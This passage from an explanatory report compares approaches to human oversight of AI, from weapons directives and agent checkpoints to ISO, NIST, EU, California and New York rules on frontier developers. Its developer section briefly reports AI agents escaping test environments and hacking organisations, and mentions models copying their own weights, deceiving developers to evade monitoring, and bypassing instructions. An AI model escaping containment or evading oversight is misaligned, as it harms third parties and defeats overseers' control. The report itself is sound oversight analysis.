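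Even if both governments accepted Bessent's version, it would leave open the main question of whether a human must approve each attack. A commander who sends out a drone for two hours and an officer who approves each of its attacks are both "involved" in a military decision. The commander's role would satisfy Directive 3000.09, while the officer's is closer to what the HALO Act would require.

### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

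Baum and Laux suspected that limits set in advance could still work for AI agents that act too fast for people to follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops that idea. Its example is an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, dozens of times an hour. Approving every action would save her little work, but if she only checked monthly totals, she could miss a reply that revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

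They propose that she oversee the agent in three phases:

1. Before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation. She might forbid it to discuss unpublished work and require it to pass on any message from a journalist.
2. The agent then acts by itself within the agenda. She steps in only when it meets one of the conditions, such as a high level of uncertainty.
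3. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for next time.

The directive requires a weapon to break off or ask the operator when it can't stay within its limits, which is much like an escalation condition. The main difference is that a weapon's limits are mostly times and places, while the agenda also includes values. A human assistant learns over the years which colleagues are sensitive about their data, and people can ask the assistant whether they understand why it matters. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this with an AI agent, so they have to state such things explicitly beforehand.

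The arrangement can fail if the research leader forgets a rule, the system translates one badly into its settings, the agent breaks one, or she misses a breach in the logs. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for what the agent did even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair if she could have restricted the agent, but much less fair if the supplier gave her only a text box for instructions.

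They also argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act and intend it to complement intervention during use. A provider that offered only an agenda would struggle to show that an overseer can override an output "in any particular situation".

### The four questions for judgement in advance

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
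|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, before use | Senior officials, then the commander | To refuse approval, and to decide where and when to use the weapon | Test results, legal reviews and training on the weapon's limits | Not specified |
| Directive 3000.09, during use | Trained operators | To turn functions on and off, and to stop attacks by operator-supervised weapons | Clear feedback on the system's status | For operator-supervised weapons, enough to prevent "unacceptable" damage |
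| Red Cross position (proposal) | The weapon's human users | To supervise, intervene and deactivate | Enough to predict the weapon's effects | Enough to intervene, with a limit on how long the weapon operates |
| Anticipatory oversight (proposal) | The person who delegates the task | To set and revise the agenda, and to step in on escalation | Logs and the agent's justifications | Mostly before and after the task |

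### What the commander couldn't have known

The most serious objection is that a judgement made in advance can't account for what the system later does or encounters. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy armoured vehicles in an area of 25 square kilometres for two hours, because surveillance shows no civilians there. After 40 minutes, a column of refugees arrives and starts passing between the vehicles. The decision was careful and lawful when the commander made it, but it is now wrong, and there may be nobody watching the drones.

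Supporters reply that limits can cap the harm even when nobody foresees the cause. If the commander had authorised only 30 minutes, the drones would have stopped before the refugees arrived. A drone with two missiles can fire only twice, however badly its software fails. Similarly, the research leader's agent can't reveal unpublished results if it has no access to them.

Limits set in advance work best when they don't depend on the system's own judgement. Limits on fuel, ammunition and access rights hold even if the software misreads the situation, while an instruction to "avoid civilians" depends on the software recognising them. Limits on single actions may also not prevent harm that builds up. An agent that may spend up to €500 per purchase could still spend €50,000 in a hundred purchases, so it also needs a limit on the total.

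Tight limits make a system less useful. A drone that must return after 30 minutes may not find its target, and an agent with no access to the files can't answer questions about them. Commanders and companies will therefore be tempted to loosen the limits. The directive leaves that choice largely to the commander, which is a good reason to write at least some maximums into the rules. Even one strike on the wrong building would be unacceptable, however tight the limits, so a decision made in advance is a poor substitute for having a person check the target when there is time.

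## The view that each organisation should define its own oversight

A maximum has to suit the system it limits. Limiting operation to thirty minutes may be sensible for an armed drone, but it makes no sense for a fraud filter that a bank runs all year. On this view, a general standard should leave such limits to each organisation and require it to decide how people will oversee its AI, write that down and follow it.

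Management standards for quality and information security already mostly require a company to have a procedure and let the company decide what goes in it. For AI, the main examples of this approach are a US framework and an international standard, both of which can apply to almost any organisation.

### Why leave the content to the organisation

Even a single IT help desk may need several kinds of oversight. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Dayos, a software company that uses an AI agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

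The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings. A law that required approval for every action would take up engineers' time with password resets, while one that required only that someone be able to intervene would allow the agent to change security settings.

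A company also knows things that legislators don't, such as how many requests arrive each hour and which mistakes have already happened. It can change its procedure quickly, whereas a detailed statute would be hard to keep up to date as AI improves. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024.

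A written procedure gives outsiders something to check. If Dayos promises that an engineer approves every repair and its logs show 40 repairs without approval, outsiders can tell that it broke its promise without first agreeing on what "meaningful" oversight is.

But the outcome depends heavily on the company's judgement. Dayos, for example, treats password resets as fully reversible. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, the company could change it again, but it couldn't undo whatever the impostor had read in the meantime.

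### What the NIST framework asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is working on a revised version.

MAP 3.5, the item most directly about oversight, calls for oversight processes that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's own policies. An auditor could ask for the document, compare it with those policies and look for a record of the assessment. But because MAP 3.5 doesn't specify what the assessment should measure, it gives the auditor no basis for calling the oversight too weak.

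Suppose the bank with the credit-scoring system writes that its head of lending will look at the monthly totals and that nobody will review individual refusals. This arrangement satisfies MAP 3.5 if the bank's policies allow it and someone has assessed it.

MANAGE 2.4 is firmer. It calls for mechanisms to be "in place and applied", and responsibilities "assigned and understood", to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. In practice, that could mean replacing the system's output, disconnecting it from the process or switching it off. An auditor could therefore ask for a demonstration and check whether the employee on the night shift knows they are responsible for stopping the system.

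The weak point is that the organisation writes its own description of "intended use". If the bank wrote only that the system should process applications quickly, a system that quickly refused the wrong people might not meet the condition for being switched off. MANAGE 2.4 also sets no deadline for stopping a system. Under another item, MEASURE 2.6, safety metrics should reflect response times for failures, but the organisation chooses the target.

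The GOVERN items cover people's roles:

- GOVERN 2.1 asks for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear throughout the organisation.
- GOVERN 2.2 asks for training in AI risk management.
- GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.
- GOVERN 3.2 asks for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight".

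An auditor can check these items against organisation charts, training records and signed risk decisions, and interview staff to find out whether the roles are clear. A "human-AI configuration" is the way people and a system divide the work. NIST's companion playbook, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4* reproduces, says configurations "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". A policy could therefore give people no part in individual decisions and still satisfy GOVERN 3.2, as long as it said so clearly.

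An organisation can even leave out MAP 3.5, because NIST lets users select the categories that suit them. NIST also says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", so criticising the framework for not working like a law would be unfair. But it is a problem when a customer or regulator treats a company's use of the framework as evidence of good oversight.

### Oregon's test for reviewers

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), an attachment to the state's policy on responsible AI use, shows what an organisation can write. It cites GOVERN 2.1 and gives reviewers a test. Before releasing AI-assisted work, they should honestly be able to say "I am responsible for this" and accept the blame if it is wrong. For repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough, but higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements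 and concrete safeguards.

This is short enough for staff to remember, and sampling makes sense for scanned forms. A clerk who checks 200 forms out of 10,000 will get a fair idea of the error rate. The test of responsibility is less reliable because it measures the reviewer's confidence. A reviewer who trusts the system too much will find the sentence easy to say, while a careful one may hesitate over good work.

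### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 contains many of the same provisions, but a company can be audited and certified against it. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that do the auditing and certification, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026 and describes it as suitable for organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

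The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them and assess the system's impact. An annex then lists controls, which are individual safeguards. Companies usually cite these for human oversight:

- Control A.3.2 requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its own needs.
- Control A.4.6 requires it to document the people who work on the system and their competence.
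- Control A.6.2.6 requires it to define how it will operate and monitor the system.
- Controls A.9.2 and A.9.3 require it to document its processes and objectives for responsible use.

None of these controls requires a person to be able to override an output. A separate annex of guidance suggests having human reviewers with that authority, but companies don't have to follow it. They can also exclude a control if they justify the decision in a document called a statement of applicability.

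An auditor can check that this statement exists and names someone for each role, that those people have the documented competence, and that monitoring happens as described. Suppose an employer writes that an HR assistant will check 1% of the candidates its software rejects and report any problems each quarter, but gives the assistant no power to reinstate anyone. The employer could probably pass the audit if its risk assessment supports this arrangement and the assistant does the checks.

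Suppose another employer promises that a manager will carefully read every rejected application, but the manager reads only 90% of them. The auditor could record a failure, even though this employer gives candidates far more protection. Certification therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. A good auditor would question a risk assessment that made 1% look sufficient, but the employer sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

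The certificate also covers how an organisation manages AI, and doesn't show that a particular product is safe or well supervised. A customer who wants to know whether someone can stop the hiring software still has to ask.

### The unfinished guidance in ISO/IEC 42105

Another international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, may eventually help organisations decide what to write. Its scope statement (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes it as guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" for all types of organisations, throughout a system's life cycle. The standard builds on ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems.

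Work on the standard began in August 2023. ISO/IEC (2025) released a draft in November 2025, and public comments in Germany were open until 16 February 2026. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025) is the British version of the draft. The standard was still unfinished in early June 2026.

Even when it is finished, guidance of this kind will contain recommendations, not requirements, so a company couldn't breach it. It might still change audits under ISO/IEC 42001, because an auditor could ask why a company had ignored published advice. Many companies would welcome more detail. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that they set out detailed structures for risk assessment but gave too little operational guidance on carrying it out.

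### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore's framework for AI agents gives much more of that guidance. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

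IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent must get human approval before it acts, and suggests four types:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care;
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
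- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The third type is the most interesting because nobody has to list the action in advance. But it requires software that can recognise unusual behaviour, and an agent that makes the same mistake every day may look normal.

IMDA also covers how approval should work. Requests should be short and explain the risk, because a person who receives pages of raw logs is likely to click "approve" without reading them. For a complex task, letting the person edit the agent's plan may be better. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for the decision. If the supervisor can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes the supervisor a gate, since the action can't go ahead until they respond.

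Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a company can apply this. It can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. This saves engineers from approving the same command repeatedly, but months later they may have forgotten that they approved it. Tencent partly addresses this by requiring fresh approval when its monitoring flags a similar command as suspicious.

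A checkpoint is useful only if the agent can't skip it. IMDA prefers access controls that block an action over written instructions that forbid it, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

IMDA also recommends that organisations audit the people who approve an agent's actions, by tracking how often they reject or change those actions and how quickly they respond. A very short response time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. If the hiring manager in the ICO's example worked under this system, the employer would soon see how little time the manager spent on the red candidates. But IMDA doesn't say what response time is too short, and the employer could ignore the figure.

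### Why financial supervisors questioned the human in the loop

Banks also use agents, and some of their supervisors doubt that a person can check everything an agent does. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported on 21 May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought retaining overall accountability was more important. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions aren't binding.

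The main argument is that agents make too many decisions for people to check each one. In its June consultation, the FSB calls it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. If a person spends ten seconds reviewing each step of a 300-step task, the review takes 50 minutes. A bank with 1,000 such tasks a day would need about 100 full-time reviewers, who would probably stop paying attention early in the day.

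Breeden made a similar point in June, according to Computer Weekly, calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions and saying that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that financial firms had already raised the problem with the Bank. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks and technology companies suggest more "wargaming", which means simulating failures to see how a system responds. These companies would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but they could still be right.

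Overall accountability means that a bank and its senior staff answer for what its agents do, whether or not anyone approved a particular action. There is quite a strong case for putting pressure on executives, because they can narrow an agent's permissions, pay for better tests or withdraw the agent altogether, while a junior employee at the end of the process may only be able to reject one payment.

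The drawback is that accountability alone doesn't catch errors. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account on Friday, having an executive explain it in March doesn't help the customer much. An executive who is accountable for 400 agents may also know very little about any one of them, which comes close to the "illusion of human control" that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

Not every supervisor would go as far. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes an official, Merkeviciute, who wants people to check the results of AI credit assessments at many points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

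The FSB also keeps a role for human approval. Its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers a "menu" of 12 practices and says they aren't an international standard. The tenth is human oversight suited to each system's risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, and to how much the firm depends on it. It also says firms should define which actions an agent may never take and which need approval. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the consultation as favouring software for much of the routine monitoring.

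The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the FSB's final report on 16 October. A day earlier, The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek approval. This is close to Singapore's approach, and it seems better than approving every step or relying on an executive alone.

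### Who can reject a weak procedure

An organisation that defines its own oversight also pays for it, but customers or job applicants may bear most of the harm if the oversight fails. For example, a bank might save money by not hiring a reviewer, and an applicant might then be wrongly refused a loan. NIST asks organisations to collect feedback from affected communities and to let people appeal outcomes, but each organisation decides what to do with the feedback.

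The approach therefore works best when a knowledgeable outsider can reject a procedure as inadequate. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's risk management and demand changes, which may explain why financial authorities are comfortable leaving the details to firms. An employer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its own auditor, who mostly checks whether the employer does what it said it would do. An employer that follows the NIST framework may have no outside check.

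### The four questions for self-defined oversight

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Blank: the organisation assigns trained people | Someone must be able to supersede, disengage or deactivate a failing system, but otherwise blank | The system's knowledge limits and how people may oversee its output | Blank: the organisation chooses its own response times |
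| ISO/IEC 42001 | Blank: the organisation allocates roles and documents competence | Blank in the controls, though the guidance suggests power to override | Blank: the organisation decides what to monitor and document | Blank |
| IMDA framework (guidance) | Trained people with expertise in the task | To approve or reject actions at checkpoints, and sometimes to edit the plan | A short request that explains the risk | No minimum, but organisations should track response times |
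| FSB practices (guidance) | Blank: the firm decides | To approve the actions that the firm selects | Blank: depends on the system's explainability and risk | Blank |

ISO/IEC 42105 isn't in the table because its draft scope addresses none of the four questions. For the other texts, an organisation could fill in most of the blanks on one page per system, stating who the overseer is, what they can stop, what they see and how many cases they handle per hour. The number of cases per hour would be the most revealing, but apart from Singapore's advice to track response times, nothing in these texts prompts an organisation to work it out.

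## The view that oversight should fall on the developer

An organisation can set sensible limits on a system only if it understands how the system behaves. A bank can learn a lot about its own fraud filter, but it can't find out what a very capable general-purpose model does without its safeguards, or what the developer changed in last month's training. On this view, the developer's staff have to oversee such a model, because only they have access to its training, its tests and its use inside the company. The developer also has a strong interest in releasing the model, so outsiders have to oversee the developer.

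### Why the user can't judge the model

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to review contracts. The lawyers see its summaries and perhaps a log of its steps. The developer can also see the model's full written reasoning, which customers often can't, and can test versions of the model that lack the usual safeguards. If the agent does something seriously wrong once in 50,000 contracts, a firm that reviews 20 a week would see this about once every 48 years. A developer whose model handles a million such tasks a day could find about 20 cases a day, if its staff could recognise them.

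The law firm can stop using the model, but only the developer can retrain it or withhold it from everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

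Some harm also happens before a model has any customers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. No user could have pressed a stop button, and Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk uses.

Neither the developer nor a clerk who knows the individual case can replace the other's oversight, partly because the developer knows much less about its customers' work.

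### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes the Act's definition of this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

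Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the models, and report serious incidents, according to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

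The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is far more detailed than the Act. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Each company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and decides which safeguards each tier needs. One tier might cover models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

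This decision is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the company defines "acceptable" and then judges its own model against that definition, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who sees the results

The company must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the company must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let officials read what the model did instead of relying on a score, but five are too few to reliably catch rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 1% of test runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing it in five samples.

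The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days later if it has an interim version. Officials may therefore have no time to study the report before the public can use the model. The Code lets them respond to a release but does not require them to approve it.

Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to released models, the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

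Inside the company, the Code suggests dividing responsibility between four groups:

- a board committee oversees how the company manages the risks;
- the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run research or products;
- an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

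The third role matters most because a head of product whose bonus depends on a March launch is a poor judge of whether to delay it. But the risk officer still works for the same company, and the chief executive may be able to replace them.

### How fast companies must report incidents

Under the Code, the time limit depends on the harm. It runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

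- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to another location;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must update an unresolved case every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company must also analyse the root cause, including which outputs led to the incident and which safeguards failed. The AI Office can use this information to compare incidents across companies that would otherwise keep them secret from each other.

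### Models used only inside the company

The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But the Act can still cover internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes applies only if the model has no systemic risk.

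A company might therefore have to meet the duties if its accountants used its strongest unreleased model every day, but might not if it only ran experiments on that model. This distinction is hard to draw at an AI company, because an engineer who uses an unreleased model to write its successor's code is both using a working tool and doing research.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

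Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run.

The first test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting.

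The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A law firm that used the same models could not have answered any of these questions, which is the best practical argument for putting the duty of oversight on developers.

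*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg in reporting that formal investigations could open in December or January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A research exemption is defensible, since officials can't supervise every experiment and a company might run fewer safety tests if each one created legal risk. But Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether the model was a product or a prototype. If the exemption covers such cases, the strictest EU rules don't cover the stage when only the developer can intervene.

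Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

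The law doesn't set the content of that framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks, so a developer that promised very little and kept its promise would comply. Publication still adds some pressure, because journalists and competitors can compare frameworks and the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own.

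According to PolicyRisk, large developers releasing a model must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 is clearer than EU law about developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Their frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight mechanisms.

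Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into three companies during a test and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it, whereas the EU's Code would require developers to report a serious cyberattack within five days.

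The public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. SB 53 doesn't let anyone outside the company order it to stop training, using or releasing a model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 because of amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature when she signed it in December 2025. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

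A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports, so it could be more active than California's emergency office, which mostly receives information. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though the publicity may matter more than the fine to a company with billions in revenue.

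The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped this ban, so the act lets New York officials demand reports and seek penalties but not block a release. Like SB 53, the act seems to cover risks from internal use.

### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and powers to control the pace of development. Embedded evaluators, some of whom Anthropic has already begun working with, would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could presumably notice a worrying result months before it appeared in a report.

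The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a power to block deployment. The difference matters because a ban on release wouldn't stop a model that escapes during testing.

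It also goes further than a confidential draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model's release or use only if there is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but evaluators who wanted to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

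The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That approach would let California and New York keep their rules and add stricter ones.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. In September, Karpf (2026) had already questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

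Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but the objection about small companies depends on who the law covers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues, and a federal law could do the same. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify, so exempting them has a drawback too.

The charge is more convincing when applied to a company trying to catch up. If a lab with 80 staff had to host evaluators, pay auditors and wait 90 days between models, it might never reach the frontier, and the existing leaders would keep their position. Public funding for evaluators would reduce that problem and make the evaluators more independent. Mowshowitz makes the opposite objection, that even Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

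Congress hadn't adopted any of the proposals by early December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### The four questions for developers

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act with the Code of Practice | Executives, a board committee and the AI Office | The company may proceed only if risks are acceptable, and the Commission can have models recalled | Test results, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days to report incidents, but no minimum for review before release |
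| SB 53 | The developer's staff, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | The developer follows its own framework, and no outsider can order a stop | Published frameworks and confidential summaries on internal use | 15 days to report incidents, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | The developer's staff and a new state office | The state can seek penalties but can't block a release | Published frameworks and incident reports | 72 hours to report incidents |
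| Amodei (proposal) | Embedded evaluators, auditors and the government | The government could block training or releases | Access similar to an employee's | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next |

Amodei's waiting period is the only minimum time in the table. The other figures are deadlines for reporting past events. A wait helps only if people use it to examine the model, so a law would also need to specify what evaluators must do during those weeks.

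### Oversight without the phrase

The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, defended the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by saying AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control". But the laws rarely use the phrase "human oversight". Article 14 uses it for supervising a system in use, whereas a developer's most important decisions concern a whole model. Drafters therefore write about risk assessments, frameworks and incidents, and let the company decide who acts on them.

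Many of those people still oversee the model in the ordinary sense. A board committee can postpone a release, for example, and an AI Office official can start the process of recalling a model. The Californian official who receives a summary on internal use has less power. If the summary describes a model that keeps getting around its monitoring, the official can warn others in government but can't make the developer switch the model off.

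## Whether controls listed as equivalent ask for the same thing

By the end of 2027, an employer that uses the same hiring software in Paris, Denver and San Francisco will have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's rules on automated decisions. A large customer may also ask it for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A single AI decision can breach several laws at once, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out, so the penalties can add up.

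To avoid starting again for each text, the employer can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the controls of one law or standard to those of another. Several of these texts mention human oversight, so a crosswalk will usually put their oversight controls in the same row. But a company that complies with one may not comply with the others.

### How a company uses a crosswalk

To make a crosswalk, someone divides each text into controls and records which pairs seem related. A company then collects evidence for one control, such as a record of who attended a training course, and files it under every control in the same row of the crosswalk.

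According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers 39.5% of EU AI Act* (2026), by The Art of Service, an organisation with evidence for the ISO standard has already satisfied 17 of the Act's 43 controls. If each control takes eight hours of work, that saves 136 hours. The Art of Service sells compliance tools and charges $299 for the full report.

The percentage depends partly on how the vendor chose to divide the Act. The vendor divided it into 43 controls and counted Article 14 as one of them. If it had counted the five abilities in Article 14(4) separately, the percentage would probably have changed, even though the employer's software and staff would be the same.

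The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. The Art of Service's *AI governance* counts 38 requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 and calculates that a company following the NIST framework has evidence for 30 of them. It also calculates that a company complying with the AI Act has evidence for 48 of the NIST framework's 72 requirements. The vendor warns that the figures in the reverse direction are usually very different.

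It also describes the value of existing evidence differently on two pages. Its page about Article 14 calls that evidence "the starting point", which is reasonable. The page with the percentage describes the 17 controls as "already satisfied", so an employer could conclude that those controls need no further work. A disclaimer in The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* describes the mappings as "AI-assisted interpretations" that don't replace the official standards.

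### Five ways two controls can relate

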